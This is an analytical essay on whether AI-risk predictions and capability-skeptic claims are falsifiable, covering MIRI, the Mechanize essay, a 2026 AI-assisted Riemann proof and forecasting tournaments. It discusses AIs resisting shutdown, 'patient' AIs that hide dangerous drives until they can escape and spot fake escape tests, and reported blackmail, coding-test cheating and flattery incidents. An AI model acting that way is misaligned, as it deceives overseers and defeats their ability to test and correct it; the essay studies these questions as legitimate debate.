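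Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups of the example, called this a misreading. He said MIRI was pointing out a gap in the theory of rational agents, which was that nobody could write a simple formal description of an optimizer that would fill the cauldron without serious side effects. A working bucket-filler wouldn't have refuted this, he said, and older kinds of software could already fill buckets in 2016. The reader replied that those programs weren't general, whereas GPT-4 roughly is. The reader added that GPT-4 was smart enough to know what being shut down would mean, and clumsy enough that people would have noticed if it were trying to prevent it.

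Whether GPT-4's tameness counts against MIRI depends partly on whether GPT-4 was an AGI. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, insisted that it was. He argued that GPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that people can do entirely in text, and that those who disagreed were usually comparing it with experts. He thought he might have accepted this definition of human-level AGI in 2014, so he would be moving the goalposts if he rejected it now.

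Demski also noticed that people who worry about AI tend to use "AGI" to mean "the sort of AI which kills all the humans unless it is aligned". Under that definition, a harmless system can hardly ever count as evidence about AGI, because they can take its harmlessness as a sign that it isn't AGI. Another commenter wanted to reserve the term for AI capable of unlimited technological progress, since history would then move at AI speed. Demski agreed that this threshold matters but preferred to call it "transformative AI". His solution is better, because giving the new idea its own name leaves the old claims about AGI open to refutation.

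### Long tasks and "wanting"

Demski was commenting on a late 2023 post by Soares about why AI was so tame. Soares observed that AI was still bad at long projects, such as a large engineering job or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and that it didn't seem to want much. He claimed that these two facts are connected. To finish a long project, a system has to keep steering toward the result despite obstacles, and this is what wanting the result looks like from outside. A chess program already does this in a small way by steering toward checkmate however you move.

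Someone had summarized Soares's post as claiming that language models aren't intelligent, and then attacked it for moving the goalposts. Demski didn't think Soares had said that. But he agreed that it would be unfair to deny that GPT-4 has human-level intelligence because it can't write a coherent series of novels, since most people can't either.

The charge is stronger when applied to danger instead of intelligence. In MIRI's earlier stories, a general AI resists being switched off because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. GPT-4 seemed fairly general and showed little sign of this, and Soares then tied such drives to long tasks. That changed what a worried person should expect from a system like GPT-4, after people had already seen how GPT-4 behaved. By Lakatos's standard it could still be a good revision, because it makes a new prediction, that AI should want things more as it gets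 better at long tasks. Researchers can test this now that an AI can work on a single problem for days.

Researchers would first have to settle what counts as wanting. Soares uses the word in a behaviorist sense, to describe only what a system does. If wanting just means continuing to work toward an assigned result despite obstacles, then any AI that finishes a long task wants something by definition, and the claim can't fail. The claim becomes testable if wanting also includes things nobody assigned, such as avoiding shutdown or getting around developers' limits. Researchers could give an AI tasks of increasing length, place the same limit in its way once in each task, and count how often the AI breaks it. If that rate stayed flat as the tasks grew from minutes to days, Soares would be wrong about the part that matters for safety.

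### The Mechanize essay

Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In November 2025, he and his two co-founders returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to the new book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that current training methods give AIs strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such AIs are much more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

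Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AIs that exist before the disaster. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's friendliness weak evidence, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Many motives are compatible with bringing cookies, but nobody takes the possibility of poison seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

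Barnett and colleagues also renewed the charge from 2023. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet always say afterward that their theory allowed for it. It doesn't matter to Barnett and colleagues whether the two men reinterpret their old claims or the claims were too vague to begin with. MIRI's older texts fit the charge of vagueness better, since they already contained the distinction between knowing and caring but no standard for success.

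Mechanize's founders have an obvious interest in the answer, and they open the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. That is a reason to check their argument. The cookie comparison leaves out that we trust the coworker because we have known many people who could have poisoned their colleagues and didn't. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could kill everyone and get away with it. S.K., who posted a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The best models can also probably tell when someone is testing them.

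S.K. answers the charge of unfalsifiability less well. Directly after the passage about reinterpreting old claims, S.K. replies that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give an AI. This may be true, but it leaves open what Yudkowsky and Soares would accept as evidence against their view.

### Falsifiable against which rival

A better answer is that falsifiability is relative. A theory can make risky predictions compared with one rival but none compared with another. Dropping stones from a tower can test Newton's theory of gravity against Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster, but not against Einstein's theory, which predicts practically the same fall. Nobody would call Newton's theory unfalsifiable for that reason.

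The dispute about AI misbehavior works the same way. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extreme flattery by ChatGPT, and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. They say the list fits their theory of "alien drives" and contradicts the theory that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviors are distinctly human. Both claims can be correct. The incidents count somewhat against the theory that niceness is easy, but they can't show whether an AI's drives are alien or human.

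S.K. suggests possible evidence of a drive that few people have, a fascination with spirals that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Claude models, but this is only one odd habit. The theory of human drives is also very hard to refute. People have committed almost every kind of crime, so its defenders can call nearly anything a harmful AI does "human". The label isn't very reassuring either, since people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide, as S.K. notes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position, granting that the worry about strange, inhuman drives has force but finding it less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

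We can use invented numbers to see what we can learn from good behavior. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe, reckless or patient. A reckless AI has dangerous drives and acts on them early. A patient AI also has dangerous drives, but behaves well until it could win. The chance of a year without a serious incident is 0.95 for a safe AI, 0.9 for a patient one and 0.1 for a reckless one. Researchers then convincingly fake a chance to escape control. The probability that the AI does not take it is 0.98 if it is safe, 0.5 if it is patient and 0.1 if it is reckless.

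| What we have seen so far | Safe | Reckless | Patient | Dangerous in either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One quiet year | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Two quiet years | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Two quiet years, then the AI ignores the fake escape | 0.69 | Under 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

As Yudkowsky and Soares say, quiet years barely distinguish a safe AI from a patient one. But anyone who thought the AI might be reckless must be less worried overall after the first quiet year. Further quiet years add little evidence, so the fake escape is a much more informative test. If a patient AI recognized the fake, however, it would ignore it just as a safe AI would, and the probability of danger would stay at about 0.48. S.K.'s point about models that know someone is testing them therefore makes the theory harder to refute and a clean test result less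 reassuring.

The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's list. They can fairly give an AI's bad behavior more weight than its good behavior, since developers train for good behavior and any blackmail happens despite that training. But if the incidents support their theory, a year without any would have been at least slight evidence against it.

### What each side would count against itself

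The six questions for judging skeptics' revisions give mixed results here. MIRI's claim that an AI can know what people value without caring about it does well on timing, because it was in print years before GPT-4, but it predicts little about the next few models. Soares's claim about wanting came later and predicts more. The book's theory does worst on the question of whether any result would end the revising, since it expects most of the decisive evidence only after the AI is too powerful to stop. That may be correct, but the book then needs to be clearer about which earlier results would lower confidence in its theory.

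Several people in the dispute did name something they would count, or gave a strong hint.

| Who | What would count against them | Could anyone see it before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Readable thinking in language models counts slightly; he named nothing in the exchange that would overturn his conclusion | Yes, but he expects it to change little |
| Soares | A model trained only on text from before 1990 works out an indirect way to give a superintelligence good goals | Yes, but he says this would mainly show deep thinking, not safety |
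| Bensinger | Trial-and-error engineering produces an AI that can do a world-changing job and still accepts correction | Only once AI is very powerful |
| Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who defends MIRI's reading | Language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, with no separate filter to help | Yes |
| Barnett in 2023 | Models soon afterward still judge outcomes less reliably than people do | Yes, and he offered to bet on it |
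| Barnett and colleagues in 2025 | Specific evidence that AIs are hiding hostile motives | Possibly, but they don't say how much they would need |

Kovarik gives the most useful answer from those who warn of catastrophe. He agrees with MIRI that predicting human preferences was never the problem, but concedes that current language models do care about our preferences in some sense. His concern is whether they will still care when they become much more powerful, and he named a result that developers could achieve with models no stronger than today's.

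Barnett's position in 2023 was easier to refute than the one he and his co-founders took in 2025. In 2023, he offered to bet on a particular near-term ability. In the 2025 essay, he and his co-founders ask for "specific evidence" of hostile motives but dismiss the incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares list, on the grounds that they are rare and humanlike. A risk skeptic who would dismiss the next six incidents for the same reasons has a theory that is just as hard to refute as the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

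The two sides do disagree about one thing that could be observed in time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are somewhat like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They expect developers to find and fix problems as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes that work on weak AIs will fail on one that could take over. S.K. accepts that their argument would be wrong if methods tested on weaker AIs carried over easily to stronger ones.

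Developers could test this each time they build a more powerful model, by applying the previous model's safety methods unchanged and recording which ones still work. Barnett and colleagues should worry more if most of the methods kept failing, and Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less if the methods kept working through several large jumps in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that the final jump, to an AI able to defeat everyone, is unlike the earlier ones, but they would need to say beforehand how much a long run of successes would reduce their confidence. Under the two-way constraint, that reduction can't be zero if they would treat a run of failures as support.

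## The 2026 mathematics results as a test of both sides

In the fall of 2026, AI passed a mathematical milestone that capability skeptics and people who warn of catastrophe had both discussed beforehand, so we can compare what each group said afterward with its earlier statements.

### What happened in October and November

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √n. Most mathematicians had believed it for decades, but nobody could prove it.

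On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. One result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with a bound that grows roughly like n<sup>7/8</sup>. For n = 10<sup>16</sup>, this bound is about 10<sup>14</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>8</sup> under the full hypothesis.

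On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge held back the written draft, 250,000 pages of what he considered "slop". The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems and passed all his checks, including six separate checking programs.

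Alpöge did a good deal of the work himself. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes steering the project toward two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers long ago. One proof counts how many times over a function is zero at a point, and this count has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

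Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted one in 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Claude itself put the probability of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

### Whether anyone had named the proof as a warning

Shortly after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This is a claim about the past, so we can check it.

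The clearest support comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. According to Häggström, Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems" if one exists. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky named solving the problem as a dangerous threshold. These warnings came about two years in advance.

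In the older examples that people remember, the Riemann hypothesis is mostly a goal given to an AI rather than a test of its ability. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that an AI told to solve the hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers, and a leading textbook was repeating the idea by 2003. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material for the same purpose in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In both stories, the danger comes from how far the AI will go to reach its goal, and Minsky's AI could ruin the planet without ever finding a proof. Any problem hard enough to reward extra computing power could replace the hypothesis in these stories.

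In November, someone did give an AI the goal described in those stories, and as far as anyone has reported, it seized nothing. If Anthropic had caught Claude stealing computing power to finish the proof, people would have cited the theft as support for Bostrom's worry. Claude's good behavior therefore has to count against that worry, but only slightly, because Bostrom was describing an AI powerful enough to get away with such a theft.

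Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, almost added another false example. He had meant to cite a 2019 post by Scott Alexander, then reread it and found that Alexander's example was a different famous problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Alexander was also speculating about what a vastly bigger GPT-2 might be able to do, not about what would be dangerous. Häggström admitted the mistake, which is easy to make because both problems come up constantly in discussions of powerful AI.

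Yudkowsky is right that people named this milestone in advance. The claim that people did so "over the last three decades" is much harder to defend, since the statements Häggström and Snider cite go back only to 2024.

Sutherland didn't say why such an AI would be dangerous. He may have assumed that any AI able to solve this problem would be far beyond people at nearly everything. If so, his inference had the same form as Hofstadter's about chess, and solving the problem without such broad ability would undermine it in the same way. His remark hasn't come true so far, at least taken literally. Mathematicians' jobs were among the first things people worried about after the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he spent the day of the announcement checking the proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

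### Enriched uranium

Yudkowsky compares the news of the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. He doesn't say that the AI behind the proof is already deadly, but he thinks the methods that produced the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

This is a weaker claim than Sutherland's. Anyone who believed in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis would itself be a menace, and who now says only that it may lead to one, has reinterpreted the milestone in order to stay worried. Capability skeptics are accused of goalpost shifting for the same kind of retreat.

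The uranium comparison also assumes part of what it is meant to illustrate. Physicists know that the centrifuges that enrich uranium to 15% can also enrich it to 90%, and that reaching 15% takes most of the work, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI that is good at mathematics.

Yudkowsky's point about selection is better. After the October results, a skeptic could say that AI had tried a huge number of famous problems and solved the ones that happened to suit it. That explanation is weaker for a problem that people had singled out beforehand, for the same reason that researchers trust a hypothesis more if someone registered it before the experiment. Selection is still a possible explanation, though, because people had also singled out P versus NP, which AI hasn't solved.

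Häggström reads the proof much as Yudkowsky does. He argues that AI research draws on many of the same skills as mathematics, software engineering and computer security, the three fields in which AI has improved fastest over the past year. He thinks the best AIs may be able to start improving themselves in a runaway spiral "within months", and he considers the upheaval in mathematics "small potatoes" by comparison. His record on this question is decent. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) quotes himself saying at a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI over a human to solve the problem, and that if anything happened in the near term, AI would be involved.

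### What a few quiet weeks show

Mowshowitz heads one part of his post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", which is his answer to why nothing terrible followed if the proof was a warning sign. A day later, in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gave thanks "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

"Not much" is correct for anyone who expected trouble to take months or years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI able to prove the hypothesis is already an immediate danger, and that a dangerous one would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first two weeks. After two quiet weeks, the probability of danger falls from 30% to 29%. If they had put the chance of a catastrophe in that time at 90%, it would fall to 4%. The people who gave the early warnings didn't say how long it would take, so their warnings can't be refuted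 now, but they were also less useful. Häggström did give a timescale, so if a year or two passes without AI dramatically speeding up its own development, that should count heavily against his view.

Snider goes further and argues that the proof is good news about alignment. He agrees that it makes rapid progress in AI research more likely, but calls it lucky that superhuman research arrived before AIs that can act widely in the world on their own. He also thinks Claude behaved well when it could have cheated or given up. He doubts that Alpöge would have known better if Claude had said the problem was beyond it. An AI this capable and cooperative might also be able to do safety research.

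A commenter replied that this depends on whether researchers can achieve robust alignment at all. The proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But if alignment is harder than P versus NP, or impossible, AI is now good enough to help build its successors and may still be far from able to make them safe.

Snider is right that Claude's good conduct deserves some weight, but he claims too much when he says the "sharp left turn" didn't happen. The term refers to the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior doesn't. Snider himself describes Claude as excelling at mathematics but still lacking broad ability in the world, and an AI like that hasn't reached the point where the turn would be expected.

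### Marcus and the human guide

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), written two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows little about general intelligence. He wrote that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI for months, and that the work relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, while fields like medicine have nothing comparable. The result reminded him of Deep Blue, "an absolutely amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way".

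He is right about the guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that this proof seems to have needed its human expert, but that other recent AI results apparently didn't. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each, so expert guidance can't explain them. The hardest problem was still beyond what AI could do alone, but that is a much smaller limit than critics of AI had in mind a year earlier.

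Marcus also argues that AGI would not have needed a human to guide the process. This standard is stricter than his own 2023 definition, which only requires AI to be comparable to people. Every mathematician who tried to settle the hypothesis over 167 years failed, and we don't usually take that as evidence that mathematicians lack general intelligence.

### Marcus and Lean

The argument about Lean is stronger, partly because Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. If a computer can check whether a proof is valid, developers can have an AI attempt millions of problems and reward it for each success. They can't do the same for running a hospital. Marcus can claim the mathematics results as support for this argument, unlike skeptics who started making it only after the results came out.

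Marcus predicted which field would gain most from AI, but not how far it would get. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could consistently believe that mathematics was the most promising field for AI and that this problem was still hopelessly out of reach. If Marcus believed both, he was right about the field but badly underestimated how far AI would get in it, and he should say so. In his November post, he mentions only the prediction that came true.

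After the October release, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI's system might be a legitimate step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training method or how often the system failed. That was a fair response, and he named the kind of evidence that would help. In his November post, six weeks later, he leaned clearly toward the narrow explanation without supplying any of the facts he had asked for. His new evidence was mainly the human guidance, which the October results mostly lacked.

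The charge that Marcus merely relabelled a success as a trick is only partly fair. He had the criterion beforehand, and in October he left room for the other answer. His comparison with Deep Blue is harder to defend, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use for programming and office work. The comparison does hold in that both succeeded at tasks with a definite right answer.

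The "brute force" description is also doubtful. Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of surprising ideas, though his praise deserves some discount because he works for Anthropic and was describing the proudest moment of his career. The shortened proof is stronger evidence. Marcus complained that the proof was 250,000 pages and "hardly elegant", and three days later Sernau's team had cut the Lean code by more than 99%. At 50 lines to a page, what remained would fill about 1,500 pages. That is still very long, but the cut shows that the original length reflected how Claude had written the proof more than what the proof needed.

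In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) prefers to compare the proof with Move 37, AlphaGo's startling move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans at perhaps the hardest thing they do. Move 37 better matches the surprise Alpöge describes. But AlphaGo's skill at Go didn't extend to other kinds of work either, so Marcus could accept the comparison and keep his conclusion.

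Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI's recent methods work best where success is easy to test. Marcus finds this reassuring because success is hard to test in most of medicine, business and robotics, while Yudkowsky finds it alarming because he thinks success is easy to test in AI research. Marcus's post leaves AI research out of its list of fields, so he hasn't answered the argument that worries Yudkowsky most. Researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but a full-sized test can take months and be very expensive, and no program can certify beforehand that an idea will work. AI research is therefore easier to check than running a business but much harder to check than a proof.

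### "Easier than expected"

Someone on X suggested that if AI solved a problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares granted this but replied that when the problem is the Riemann hypothesis, "it's maybe time to worry" that radically more efficient AI algorithms will also be easier to find than expected. Häggström considers the original suggestion "mostly cope".

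The suggestion is sound but limited, and there is some independent evidence about how hard the problem was. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had also been working on a proof without AI, and a colleague posted Masullo's 940-page draft on the same day. If the draft had been correct, it would have shown that people could already solve the problem without AI. But readers using AI models found problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

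Soares's reply matters because it keeps people from using the suggestion only where it is comforting. Everyone judged the hypothesis to be hard mainly because people had been trying to prove it since 1859 and had failed. Our belief that nobody will soon find a far more efficient way to build AI has a similar basis, though researchers have been trying only for decades. If human failure is a poor guide to what is hard for a machine, it is also weak evidence that such a method is far off.

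The two problems differ in one important way: mathematicians were nearly certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they had good reason to think a proof existed, whereas a radically better AI algorithm may not exist, or may need hardware that nobody has. But children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, which suggests that present methods are a long way from the limit. I think Soares is right that the proof should make people less confident that AI research will stay hard, though it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

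### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Other critics deny that the AI met the conditions. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that proofs have always been things that mathematicians can understand and share. A proof lets you check a claim for yourself. Formal proofs, which a machine checks line by line, can establish that a statement is true without giving anybody this understanding. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of such proofs may lead mathematicians to develop a new ideal of proof.

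The essay's idea of proof is much older than the result it is now being used against. Its timing would be more suspicious if it were the "radical new definition" that the magazine publishing the essay said it was. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many for a person to work through by hand. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their work as a proof would change what the word meant, because people couldn't survey it. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that people were uneasy because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with it. De Toffoli's own 2021 paper *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* described proof as tailored to human agents, not just a deduction from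 axioms.

The essay therefore does very well on timing, but what follows about AI is less clear. Mathematicians now routinely treat the four-color theorem as proved. Someone who puts "proof" in scare quotes for Claude's work should do the same for Appel and Haken's proof of that theorem. Anyone can also run the checking programs, as Sutherland and Rubinstein did, so believing the result requires trusting some software but not taking Anthropic's word for it.

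Intelligibility also depends partly on readers, and it can change. With help from three AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof for ordinary number theorists, though it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that he hasn't proved in it. Sernau's team has released a longer edition of its code, meant to be readable. If mathematicians understand the argument in 2028, it will become a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard, but what Claude did in November 2026 won't have changed. Their standard therefore measures what mathematics has gained so far, not what Claude could do.

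Some of AI's results are readable. According to Torres, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how well people had "digested" them, from a human-readable argument about fluid flow at the top to the Riemann proof at the bottom.

### What mathematicians had valued before

A gentler version of this argument is that proving theorems was never the main point of mathematics. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to start a machine learning company, made it in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), months before AI's biggest results. He describes a theorem of his that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the language to state it. He opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

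Bessis was already responding to AI's progress, but he made a claim that later events could test. His subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", would lead us to expect a famous theorem that came with very little understanding, which is what happened in November.

He also admits that, under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earned no credit and the best jobs went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. His own standing rose because he settled a well-known conjecture, although he considers the definitions behind it his better work. Mathematicians who now say that theorems hardly matter are therefore contradicting how they treated one another for generations. Those who objected to that system before it was convenient, such as Thurston and Bessis, have a stronger claim to the argument than the rest.

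In March 2026 Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. Experts can check that forecast by reading the proof. Marcus says he hasn't heard of any new techniques, but Alpöge says the proof contains several. Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of modern number theory. In November, nobody outside the project understood the proof well enough to settle the matter.

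The weakest of these responses came from a colleague of Häggström's, who told him within a week of the announcement that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström called this moving the goalposts. He pointed out that a mathematical question takes years to become famous, and AI had been capable of independent research for less than a year, so it could hardly have met that standard.

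We don't know what the colleague had said before, so the charge of goalpost shifting isn't proved in the strict sense. Bessis also shows that a person can sincerely rank posing problems above solving them. But the standard needs to be improved. Mathematicians could collect new conjectures from people and AIs, hide where each came from, and ask experts which ones they would most like to work on.

### What later results would decide

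| Response | What its supporters had on record | What should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is a sign of danger | Sutherland's remark and Yudkowsky's post, both from 2024 | AI keeps solving famous problems for years but adds little to AI research |
| The proof is good news for alignment | Nothing this specific | Developers catch AIs cheating or hiding results in long research projects |
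| The ability is limited to fields where answers are easy to check | Marcus's 2024 prediction, as he describes it | AI makes equally impressive discoveries in biology or medicine |
| The problem was easier than expected | Nothing; most forecasts assumed it was very hard | Experts find that the proof needed ideas far from anything they knew |
| A proof must be intelligible, so this triumph is empty | Tymoczko in 1979, Thurston in 1994, De Toffoli in 2021 | Mathematicians learn the proof's ideas and use them elsewhere |
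| Only posing great questions is creative | Bessis made a related point in April 2026 | Experts prefer AI's questions when they don't know the source |

Many people have already picked P versus NP as the next test. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about. Within days of the announcement, the chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on prediction markets. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but considers the rise an overreaction.

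A solution would be astonishing, but it would do little to settle the argument between Marcus and Yudkowsky, since both expect AI to do well where a computer can check the answer. They disagree about what happens as checking gets slower and less reliable. Researchers could compare AI's progress in mathematics, chip design, AI research and drug development, roughly in order of increasing difficulty. If progress drops sharply between mathematics and chip design, Marcus was right about the narrow route. If AI research keeps pace with mathematics while drug development lags, Marcus will have been right about medicine and Yudkowsky about AI research, the field that worried him.

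## Whether the two sides revise differently

After the Riemann proof, Marcus argued that the milestone showed little about general intelligence, while people who had called it a sign of danger argued that the danger was still to come. Cases like this suggest that capability skeptics revise what a passed test means, whereas people concerned about risk revise the date of the catastrophe or the route to it. Soares revised the route when he tied dangerous drives to long tasks, and someone who expected disaster in 2027 can move the date to 2030.

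### Why the sides might differ

The two sides would probably revise differently even if they were equally honest, because their claims get tested at different rates. AI companies release new models every few months, and the models pass tests in public. A capability skeptic who has named ten hard tasks may have to account for models passing several of them in a year.

Someone who predicts a catastrophe by 2100 rarely has to explain why it hasn't happened yet. Suppose they put the chance at 20%, spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower it only to about 18%. A forecast of catastrophe within ten years is much easier to refute, which may be one reason short forecasts attract so much attention.

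If the catastrophe did come, nobody would be left to score the forecast. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in a 2017 bet by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2030.

Risk skeptics have a similar problem, although critics mention it less. They predicted a quiet decade, but many of the risk-concerned did too, so a quiet decade does little to show which side is right.

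### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has the best data on what people expected from AI before it arrived. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

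By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome on each of four AI milestones.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
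| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, the combined probability implied by the experts' forecasts would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. The results weren't independent, since one better model can raise all four scores, so the experts' real advantage was much smaller.

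The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Climate experts, for example, expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

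The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view of the long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This suggests that a good record of predicting benchmark results doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe. However, most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so the result doesn't rule out a connection between forecasting AI well and judging its dangers well.

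On a forecasting question that will resolve in 2030, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Leaving the decision to Bostrom avoids a dispute over the definition of AGI, but the result will depend on his standard as well as on AI's progress.

### Eight weeks of arguing about catastrophe

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the two groups "concerned" and "skeptics". The skeptics doubted the risk rather than AI's future capabilities. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant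 thinking tasks, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

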